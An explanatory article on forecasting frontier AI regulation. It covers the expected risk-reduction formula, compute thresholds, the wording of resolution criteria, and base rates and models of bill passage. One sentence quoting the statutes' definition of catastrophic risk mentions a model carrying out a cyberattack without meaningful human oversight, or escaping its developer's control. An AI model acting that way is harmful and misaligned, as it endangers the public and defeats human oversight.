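# How forecasters estimate whether a frontier AI regulation will pass and how much it would reduce catastrophic risk

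## What is being estimated and why it takes two stages

Frontier AI regulation is law that places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its main aim is to prevent very large harms, such as a biological attack that a model helped someone prepare or a cyberattack that a model carried out unsupervised. Campaigners, funders and analysts often want two numbers about a proposal. The first is its passage probability, the chance that a stated rule becomes law by a stated date. The second is its effect, the risk of catastrophe without the rule minus the risk with it, all else equal. Multiplying the two, and adjusting for what happens to the law between signature and enforcement, gives the proposal's expected reduction in risk.

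California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework as of September 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so forecasters can still estimate whether a federal law will pass.

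### Compute thresholds

A legislature that wants to regulate only frontier models needs a test for which models qualify. The usual test is a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one step of arithmetic on the kind of number computers use to approximate real numbers. The laws count the total number of operations, not the speed of the machines. California's SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as having a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

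Compute is a stand-in for capability, which is hard to measure before a model exists. Developers know in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU's AI Act relies on this. According to its recitals, training takes so much planning that a developer should know beforehand that a model will cross the compute threshold. California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give the other motive, to follow the most advanced systems without burdening the smaller companies behind them.

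Four laws and bills show the range:

- **The EU AI Act** presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and can amend the figure as technology changes.
- **California's SB 1047** would have covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train, as the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) sets out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
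- **California's SB 53**, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, keeps the figure of 10^26 and drops the cost test. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed on December 19, 2025, originally paired 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced this with California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

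According to the law firm Linklaters, Newsom objected in his veto message that this proxy limited SB 1047 to the largest models and would miss smaller, specialized ones that might be more dangerous. A fixed figure can also miss more models as training methods change. Both problems could reduce a rule's effect, since a law cannot directly lower the risk from models it does not cover.

The statutes also define "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its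 developer or user. Forecasters tend to use the term for the chance of a very large harm by a stated date, often a harm far bigger than 50 deaths. The statutory definition is therefore narrower in the causes it covers but broader in the size of harm. An estimate that a law "cuts catastrophic risk by a tenth" means little unless the forecaster gives the size of the harm and the date.

### The basic formula

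In words, the calculation is:

**expected risk reduction = P(passes) × P(in force as written, given passage) × (risk without the rule − risk with it in force)**

In symbols, it is *p* × *f* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁). The numbers below are rounded to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any actual bill.

| Symbol | Meaning | Round number |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the rule becomes law by the stated date | 50% |
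| *f* | Chance that, having passed, it takes effect as written | 80% |
| *r*₀ | Chance of catastrophe by a stated date without the rule | 2% |
| *r*₁ | Chance of the same catastrophe by the same date with the rule in force | 1% |

The rule ends up in force with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In that case the risk is 1%; in the other 60% of cases it stays at 2%. The average risk is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points below the 2% risk if the proposal had no chance of taking effect. The formula gives the same answer: 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 percentage point = 0.4 percentage points. Results are often much smaller, so analysts sometimes use basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The reduction here is 40 basis points, or 1 chance in 250.

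The factor *f* is needed because the law that takes effect may differ from the bill that passed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to change it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A forecaster who predicted in mid-2025 that RAISE would become law was right, but if they had estimated its effect from the June text, they would have analyzed a version that never came into force.

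The risk without the rule, *r*₀, is the risk in the world as it would otherwise be, including state laws, the EU's rules and whatever precautions developers take on their own. A federal rule that merely repeated California's requirements would therefore have a small effect. A federal law could even increase risk if it preempts, or overrides, state laws that were reducing risk more.

The formula also simplifies by treating a rule that survives only in weakened form as no rule. It leaves out any good or harm that a failed bill does, for instance by changing what companies do voluntarily. It assumes that the size of the effect is independent of whether the bill passes, though a frightening AI accident could change both.

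### Who makes these estimates

Several kinds of organization produce the inputs, mostly for estimating whether a regulation will pass. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from many people, combine them, and score the forecasters once the outcome is known. The research organization RAND gathers crowd forecasts on public policy questions through its RAND Forecasting Initiative. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. People made forecasts of this sort about SB 1047 in 2024.

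The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, does work closer to estimating a regulation's effect. It convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. *About FRI* also lists "conditional policy forecasts" among its methods. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another happens. Forecasts of the chance of catastrophe if a policy is adopted and if it is not provide *r*₁ and *r*₀, respectively.

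Advocacy groups and their donors use the results to decide which bills to support and how much to spend on them. A donor usually needs to know how much the money would change *p*. If a campaign would raise the chance of passage from 50% to 52% in the example above, its expected effect is 0.02 × 0.8 × 1 percentage point, or 1.6 basis points. The donor can compare that with the campaign's cost and with other uses of the money. Opponents also have to decide where to spend. In late 2025 Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by venture capital firms and AI companies, chose as its first target the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act (Tech Brew, *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*).

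A single overall score would hide what these users need to know. Suppose a mild bill has an 80% chance of passage and would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while a strict one has a 10% chance and would lower it by a full point. If each were certain to take effect as written once passed, their expected risk reductions would be 0.08 and 0.1 percentage points, which is nearly a tie. But the mild bill would gain most from better drafting, and the strict one from more votes. Two California bills roughly fit this pattern. SB 1047, which included yearly outside audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, failed. SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure, became law a year later.

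### Why the stages differ in kind

Whether a bill passes has a public answer and a deadline. Legislatures have also voted on, shelved or amended many bills, so a forecaster can begin from a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past. That rate depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster chooses. By Bores's count, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York State passed 774. Agencies and courts also leave records of what happens after signature, though deciding whether a law was carried out "as written" takes some judgment. Because past records inform both *p* and *f*, they can be treated as one stage, the chance that the rule comes to bind anyone.

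The effect on catastrophe has no such record, since there is no set of past AI catastrophes, some under audit laws and some not, from which to calculate a rate. Waiting won't settle the matter either, because only one of the two worlds in the subtraction will happen. If the rule takes effect, nobody will observe the world that *r*₀ describes.

Even the outcome we observe is weak evidence of how much a rule reduced risk. Two people might disagree about a rule now in force, one believing that it halved the risk of a catastrophe by a stated date from 2% to 1% and the other that it did nothing. An onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. The first person gives a 99% chance of no catastrophe by that date and the second gives 98%, so if none occurs, the onlooker's confidence in the first should rise from 50% to about 50.3%. A catastrophe would be more informative but not decisive, lowering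 that confidence to about 33%. A forecaster's excellent record on bills shows skill at predicting what legislatures will do, but it is weak evidence of skill at the second stage, estimating how much a rule reduces risk.

A law may also have some of its effect by influencing later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. If so, much of the law's value depends on what legislators do with the evidence, which makes *r*₁ harder to estimate than for a rule that simply forbids something. Estimates of the effect therefore rest on expert judgment, or on models that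 break the risk into parts, and should have much wider error bars than estimates of passage.

### An invented audit law

The worked example from here on is a fictional federal law, enacted by the end of 2028, that requires an outside audit before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Every number attached to it is illustrative, not anyone's forecast.

The invented law is similar to some real ones. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audits are annual, start in 2028 and check whether the developer has complied with the act. The invented law requires an audit before each release instead. That could make it better able to stop a dangerous model, but only if the auditor examines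 the model itself and a bad result holds up the release. The one-sentence description doesn't specify either condition, and an estimate of *r*₁ depends heavily on both.

The closest counterpart in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The legislative tracker BillTrack50 summarizes it as requiring ongoing assessments of "very large" developers by licensed independent verification organizations. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would preempt new state obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It is unclear whether passing this bill would count as passing the invented law, because it provides for outside assessment but selects developers by revenue and spending,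 and the assessments are ongoing rather than a condition of each release. Two forecasters who both said "30%" for a federal audit law could disagree about whether the FRONTIER Act would qualify.

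## Writing a question that settles what counts as passing

On May 19, 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It is the only law under "enacted legislation" in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected AI bills. Someone who had predicted "a federal AI law in 2025" could claim to have been right. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* resolved to No for the same year. RAND's staff had explained in the question's background that the Act dealt with published content and did not regulate AI systems or their development. The answers differed only because of the wording, which can change a forecast as much as any later adjustment for base rates or politics.

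Forecasters settle such disputes in advance with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event happened. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who had seen only the headline of a question about AI-made songs gave estimates from about 80% to 5%, depending on the criteria.

### Four questions about federal AI law

Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* stood at 65% among 25 forecasters on January 26, 2025, ranging from 49% to 90%. RAND's crowd finished at 1% on a question with the same deadline. RAND's question required a statute that names AI explicitly and creates binding requirements, such as safety or transparency standards, banned uses, or compliance rules with enforcement. The criteria excluded executive orders, new agency rules under existing law, general privacy or cybersecurity laws, research funding and study committees.

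The prediction markets use a different test. Under the contract terms in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, a law qualifies only if it imposes one of a short list of restrictions on products that use large language models. Polymarket's contract has a similar list, which Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks the exchange, reprints in full. ClearMarket, which republishes data from both exchanges, recorded their prices on the same day in *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* and *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*

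| Question | What qualifies | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A federal bill on AI regulation | Before January 1, 2026 | 65% on January 26, 2025 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A statute with binding requirements specific to AI, including transparency standards | Before January 1, 2026 | 1% at close |
| Kalshi | A statute that bans creating language-model products, limits their training, bars certain uses, or restricts their trade across borders | By January 1, 2027 | 17% on June 3, 2026 |
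| Polymarket | A statute that bans creating or releasing certain AI systems, limits training, bars certain uses, or requires human oversight | By December 31, 2026 | 9% on June 3, 2026 |

Neither market's price is a forecast of whether the invented audit law will pass. Kalshi's list doesn't include audits, and the law would qualify on Polymarket only if the judges treated a ban on releasing unaudited models as a ban on releasing "specific AI systems or models".

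### Separating the wording from the date

Most of the gap between 65% and 1% comes from when the forecasts were made, rather than from the word "substantively". The Metaculus question had dropped to 5% by August 18, 2025, according to a list of related questions in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and stood at 1% in early November, according to a similar list in Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). The changes shown in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) imply that RAND's crowd was near 4% on May 1, and those on another forecaster's page at the RAND Forecasting Initiative imply that it had reached 1% by July 17.

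So about 60 of the 64 points disappeared while the Metaculus wording stayed the same, as the deadline approached and Congress had not acted. The remaining 4 points, the gap in mid-August, could reflect the wording or a different group of forecasters. The wide spread in January may also have had two causes, since 25 people who disagree about what "AI regulation" means will give different probabilities even if they agree about Congress.

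The 2026 contracts follow much the same pattern. Kalshi's price was 32% on March 15, according to *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists the contract. By June it had fallen to 17%, 8 points above Polymarket's 9% on the same day. Comparing Kalshi's March price with Polymarket's June price would overstate the gap as 23 points. Kalshi's clause on foreign trade might explain the 8 points, but Polymarket's list has extra items too, and both contracts trade so thinly that the difference may mean nothing.

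A cleaner test of wording compares questions on the same site, on the same day and with the same deadline. Manifold's play-money market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* allows this comparison because it sets one deadline for many kinds of law. In February 2026, its probabilities were 71% for restrictions on deepfakes of real people and 26% for restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of compute. The market was small, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a 45-point gap is too big to ignore. An analyst who used the 71% figure for a compute-based rule would overstate its expected risk reduction by a factor of 2.7.

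### The choices to make

The question first needs to specify a jurisdiction. Illinois already requires outside audits of frontier developers, so without the word "federal", the question might already be resolved by state law.

The deadline needs a day and a time zone, since "by 2028" can mean by the start or the end of 2028. Changing the deadline can change the forecast a lot. Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026), a report on a Kalshi contract, gave May 9, 2026 prices of 18% for an order before June 1, 38% before July 1 and 55% before January 1, 2027. Asking about several deadlines also exposes careless forecasts. In Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, traders gave 69% to a date before 2029 and only 66% to a date before 2030, although any law that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one.

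A question must also say whether a voluntary scheme counts as passing. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Associated Press, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026), which the Federation of American Scientists describes as the first federal review framework for frontier models. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, explain that developers may submit a model for government review up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, and that a classified benchmark will determine which models the framework covers. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The phrase "federal review before release" fits both this order and the invented audit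 law, but only the audit law would be mandatory.

A question about a named bill is easier to judge than one about a policy, but its answer can be No even if the policy becomes law. In *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), Metaculus asked whether that bill would become law with a moratorium of at least five years. If Congress had passed the same moratorium in another bill instead, the answer would still have been No. An advocacy group deciding whether to keep paying for a campaign on one bill may prefer this form. Someone estimating the chance that a rule will exist should count its passage in any bill.

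The four federal questions differ most in the minimum content they require of a law. A national copy of California's SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, would probably qualify under RAND's criteria because they include transparency standards. It would not qualify under Kalshi's because it doesn't ban or limit anything on Kalshi's list. Federal AI bills often also preempt state law, so the criteria should include a rule for whether preemption affects the outcome. Manifold hosts a preemption question whose author decided that a law that also regulated AI would count, but that implied preemption would not.

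Counting executive action can change a forecast a great deal, though real questions rarely isolate its effect. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave 35% to a law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks, compared with the 5% for a federal bill. But the broader question ran three years longer, to January 20, 2029, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from counting executive orders and agency rules. Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) falls between the two in scope, accepting a statute or a final agency rule.

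The June order shows how much doubt a vague clause can leave. On June 4, two days after the signing, a Polymarket contract on whether Trump would order federal review of AI releases by the end of the month traded at 60%, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026). A version with a July deadline stood at 59% on June 29, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* Part of the price may have reflected the chance of a second order. But traders could already read the first one, so much of the remaining doubt was probably about whether a voluntary framework counted. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was clearer because its criteria, which Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reproduces, include only measures that impose a new "requirement"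 on private developers or deployers. With 820 forecasters, it stood at 21% on July 26, well after the signing.

The last choice is which stage counts as passing. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) needed only a Senate vote. RAND required a signature or a veto override, and Manifold's question about a national law requires it to be in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after it was signed. A question that requires a signature would miss a bill that becomes law without one, which happens if the president neither signs nor returns it within ten days, Sundays excepted, while Congress is in session. Kalshi's wording, "bills that have become law", covers that case.

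### A near miss in the expert panel

Even a carefully worded question can produce a surprising answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the organizers asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert also gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

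Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count, though a casual reader of the news might well have thought the event had happened four years early, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The organizers' reading follows from the word "initial", and it makes sense because blocking a release stops the public from using a dangerous model at all, while a later order may come after the harm. But someone who wants to know whether governments will intervene against frontier models in general needs a broader question. A Polymarket contract that Orrery tracked at 44% on July 4, 2026 covers action after release, provided it generally removes public access within the US. An order aimed only at foreign nationals might still not count, because it might leave most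 of the US public with access.

### Resolution criteria for the audit law

The criteria below are for the invented law, and like everything else about it they are illustrative. The question is: will the United States enact, by the end of 2028, a federal law that requires an outside audit before the release of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations? The answer is Yes if a law meets all of these conditions:

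1. It becomes law after the question opens and no later than 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2028, by signature, by veto override, or without a signature.
2. It is an act of Congress. Any bill qualifies, including a larger one that contains the audit rule as a single provision. State laws, executive orders, agency rules under earlier statutes and voluntary agreements do not.
3. It covers every model that a private developer trains with more than 10^26 floating-point operations and offers to the US public. A lower threshold also qualifies. A higher threshold does not, and neither does an exemption based on the developer's revenue or spending.
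4. Before release, an auditor that the developer neither owns nor controls must examine the model itself, not just paperwork about it. The auditor may be a government agency.
5. The developer may not release the model until the auditor finds that it meets the law's safety standard, and the law sets a penalty for doing so.
6. The statute itself imposes the duty. An agency may fill in details, but a law that merely allows an agency to require audits does not qualify.
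7. The duty may start after 2028, and the law may also preempt state rules. Later amendment, repeal or court rulings do not change the answer.
8. The text on Congress.gov decides. If it leaves doubt, a referee chosen in advance, who has made no forecast on the question, rules from the text alone.

Conditions 4 and 5 make the question stricter than its headline, which lowers the probability of passage, but whoever estimates the law's effect then knows what the audit involves. A looser question would count weak laws as well as strong ones, so the estimated effect would be an average over unspecified laws.

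The FRONTIER Act now gets a clear No, because it fails conditions 3 and 5. A forecaster who considers that bill important should write a second question for it, with a separate estimate of how much it would reduce catastrophic risk.

### Three awkward cases

The table applies the wording of several real questions to three hypothetical measures, ignoring the questions' different deadlines. The reporting law would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports. The order and the rider would both require audits of the kind described above.

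| Question | Reporting-only law | Binding executive order | Audit rider in the defense bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kalshi, 2026 contract | No | No | Unclear |
| Polymarket, 2026 contract | No | No | Probably |
| Metaculus, statute or order | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold, law in force | No | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, once in force |
| Invented audit law | No | No | Yes |

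The reporting-only law fails conditions 4 and 5. This case is the most likely to cause an argument, because Congress might well copy the state laws, and supporters would with good reason call the result a frontier safety law. Such a law could also reduce risk, but by a different route, so its effect needs a separate estimate.

An executive order imposing the same audits would fail condition 2 because the next president could revoke it without Congress. Manifold counts an order only if it survives the first 100 days after the opposing party takes the White House. That is a sensible test of durability, but it could delay the answer for years, and the invented question has to close in 2028.

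The rider can qualify because condition 2 accepts any bill, but it would fail condition 3 if it required audits only of models that the Pentagon buys. It could also become law too late, since Congress often finishes the defense bill in December. In the 2020 cycle, Trump vetoed the bill and the Senate completed the override on January 1, 2021. The same sequence in 2028 would miss the deadline by one day, and the answer would be No.

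## Starting from how often bills become law

Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, counted 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (3.6%) became law. A forecaster who knew only that a bill was before Congress could reasonably have started from that rate.

A base rate's reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. A good class resembles the case in question and is large enough to give a reliable rate. These aims conflict because requiring more similarities, such as the same subject, stage or party in control, leaves fewer cases. The class of all bills in Congress is huge but includes bills to rename post offices, while the class of federal bills requiring audits of frontier AI models is a close match but contains almost no cases. Forecasters usually compromise by starting with a broad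 class and narrowing it one step at a time, noting how much the rate changes.

### The recent record in Congress

The 4% figure is higher than the recent rate. In the 118th Congress (2023–2024), members introduced 16,202 bills and 269 became law, or 1.7%. These totals combine the tables and lists of laws for each year in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and its second-session edition (2026). Another five laws began as joint resolutions, for a total of 274.

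The share of bills and resolutions that become law has been falling for several years. Politico Pro's *PRO GOVERNMENT PRODUCTIVITY* lists 443 laws from 13,556 bills and resolutions in 2017–2018, or 3.3%, and 344 from 16,601 in the next Congress, or 2.1%. On the same basis, the rate in the 118th Congress (2023–2024) was 1.4%. Members of that Congress introduced over 40% more measures than in 2017–2018 but enacted 38% fewer laws.

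Few bills have become law since January 2025, even though Republicans have controlled both Congress and the White House. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws from the first session, and its *Public Laws* lists 77 from the second, the latest signed on November 23, 2026. The total of 149 compares with an average of more than 380 per Congress since 1989. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributes much of the previous Congress's shortfall to divided control of Congress and the White House.

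These rates are easy to misread while a Congress is still sitting. In March 2024, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that the 118th Congress had enacted 42 bills, or 0.4% of those introduced. With two weeks to go, the total was 137, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive in the modern era*. The final total was 274. A forecaster who used the March figure as the rate for a whole Congress would have been too low by a factor of four.

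Counting measures that passed but did not become law makes the success rate too high. Rogers (2025), writing for a bill-tracking company, gives a rate of 3.3% for the 118th Congress, based on 636 measures "passed". Only 274 became law, so the rest must include resolutions that express an opinion or set a chamber's rules and never go to the president.

### Narrowing by stage and subject

A bill's progress changes its chances more than almost anything else about it. The Congressional Record's tables give these figures for the 118th Congress:

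| Stage reached | Bills | Laws as a share of that number |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,202 | 1.7% |
| Reported by a committee | 1,378 | 20% |
| Passed by one chamber | 935 | 29% |
| Passed by both chambers | 273 | 99% |

The 20% is somewhat too high as a forecast for a bill that a committee has just reported, because some bills become law without a committee report. The 2023 bill to raise the debt ceiling had no committee report and went from introduction to signature in five days. It is counted among the 269 laws but not among the 1,378 reported bills.

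A forecaster who starts from a later stage should avoid counting the same evidence twice. Every bill that passes the House has majority support there, so that support is no reason to raise the 29%.

Using a narrower class of bills can also suggest a false cause. In Nay's data, 4.3% of House bills became law, compared with 2.5% of Senate bills. But once Nay controlled for the sponsor, the text and other features, starting in the House slightly lowered a bill's predicted chance of becoming law. An advocate would therefore have gained nothing by moving a bill to the House because of the raw rates.

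For AI bills, the reference class quickly becomes too small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 federal AI-related laws from 2016 to 2025, but there is no matching count of bills introduced from which to calculate a passage rate. Steptoe's tracker listed 23 bills under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers" in June 2026, and none had become law.

Zero laws out of 23 bills is weak evidence about the underlying rate and doesn't justify cutting a forecast to near zero. If each bill had an independent 1.7% chance of becoming law, the probability of seeing no laws among 23 would be 68%. At 4% each, it would be 39%, and even at 12% it would be about 5%. The list is also a selection, the Congress had more than six months left, and many of the bills deal with chip exports or children's use of chatbots.

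### State legislatures, vetoes and parliaments

States pass a much larger share of their bills than Congress does, over 30% on average according to *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018). The paper also reports that 41% of state bills reach the floor, where the full chamber considers them, compared with about 13% in Congress. The range among states is wide, from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas, so an average across states isn't much use for a bill in a particular state.

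State AI bills become law less often than the average state bill. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, or 16%. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144, or 12%. Other counts of the 2025 laws are slightly higher. Stanford HAI found 150, counting only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", and Brennen (2026) reports 159 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

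The 2026 rate is probably lower again. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a less established source, counted 1,561 state AI bills introduced by the end of March, and Brennen counted 109 enacted by July 1. That is 7%, but the year was only half over. In 2025, states had enacted 121 of their eventual 159 AI laws by the same date. If 2026 follows that pattern, it will end with about 143 laws, which is 9% of the bills introduced by March and a smaller share of all the bills introduced that year. So the number of laws has held fairly steady while proposals have increased sharply. Many of the extra proposals may never have had much chance, in which case the falling rate doesn't mean that a serious bill has become harder to pass.

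Frontier bills are a small part of this total. Brennen writes that in 2026 a handful of states introduced bills similar to the California and New York laws, and that only Illinois was about to enact one. That suggests a rate above 12%, but with so few cases, one more success or failure would change the rate a lot.

A forecast for a state bill also has to account for a possible veto by the governor. *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, lists 113 bills that Gavin Newsom signed and 49 that he vetoed on October 13, 2025. The vetoed bills included one on AI products for children and one on automated decisions in employment. The veto rate that day was 30%, but it isn't a reliable estimate for the whole year because the day fell near the end of the signing season, when a governor may be left with the hardest decisions. Newsom had also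 vetoed SB 1047 the year before, after the legislature passed it.

Presidents rarely veto ordinary bills but often veto joint resolutions that would overturn federal agency rules. In the 118th Congress, President Biden vetoed only one bill, which would have created more federal judgeships, and 12 joint resolutions, nearly all of them to overturn agency rules. *Number of CRA bills by stage in the legislative process, 1996−2024* (Hay and Perez, 2025) reports that 37 such resolutions had passed both chambers and that presidents had vetoed 17 of them, or 46%. This rate is higher because presidents have an obvious reason to protect rules written by their own administration. The rate for ordinary bills is low partly because Congress seldom finishes a bill that the president has promised to block, so it would be wrong to apply that rate to a bill the president opposes.

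In a parliamentary system, the most useful fact is who introduced the bill. The British cabinet normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so most government bills pass, while most bills from individual members fail. A forecaster might therefore start with an 80% or higher chance of passage for a compute-threshold rule in a government bill, and a chance in the low single digits for the same text from an individual member. Both figures are rough judgments.

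The EU is closer to the first case. The European Commission normally has the sole right to propose laws, and the European Parliament and the member governments eventually adopt most of its proposals, often with heavy amendments. It is harder to predict whether a proposal will pass by a given deadline. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, so a forecasting question with a two-year deadline would have resolved to No. Some proposals fail, such as the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, three years after proposing it.

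The rate can be low even in a country with a parliament. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (Babafemi and Akinfaderin, 2020) reports that only 65 of the 460 bills introduced in Kenya from 2009 to 2019 became law. Kenya's president does not need a parliamentary majority to stay in office. The figures combine government bills with bills from individual members.

### Statistical models of bill passage

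A statistical model can weigh many features of a bill at once, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose a single reference class by hand. Nay's study is the most thorough test of this approach for Congress. It uses the text and details of House and Senate bills from 1993 to 2015, excluding resolutions. For each of the seven Congresses from 2001 on, Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have to, and then predicted whether each bill in the new one would become law.

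The text part of the model uses word2vec, which turns each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Nay fitted one language model to bills that had become law and another to bills that had failed, then scored each sentence of a new bill on how well it fit each model. He used Bayes' rule to combine the two scores with the past enactment rate for the bill's chamber, which gave a probability for each sentence. The average of these probabilities was the bill's text score.

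The other inputs describe the bill's context, including the share of the chamber held by the sponsor's party, how long the sponsor has served, the sponsor's committee posts, the number of cosponsors, the subject, the month of introduction and the bill's length. Three standard methods (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a form of logistic regression) each made predictions from the text score and the context. A final regression combined these predictions into an ensemble, using weights estimated from past Congresses.

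Nay scored the forecasts with several measures, including the Brier score and the area under the curve (AUC). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a law as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bill that became law received a higher probability than a randomly chosen bill that failed. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

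| Information used | AUC at introduction | Brier at introduction | AUC, newest text | Brier, newest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate only | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.021 |

The base rate gets an excellent Brier score of 0.035 only because few bills become law. Giving every bill a 4% chance adds almost no error on the 96% that fail. Models are better judged by how much they improve on that score, and the full model improves on it by about 17% at introduction and 40% with the newest text.

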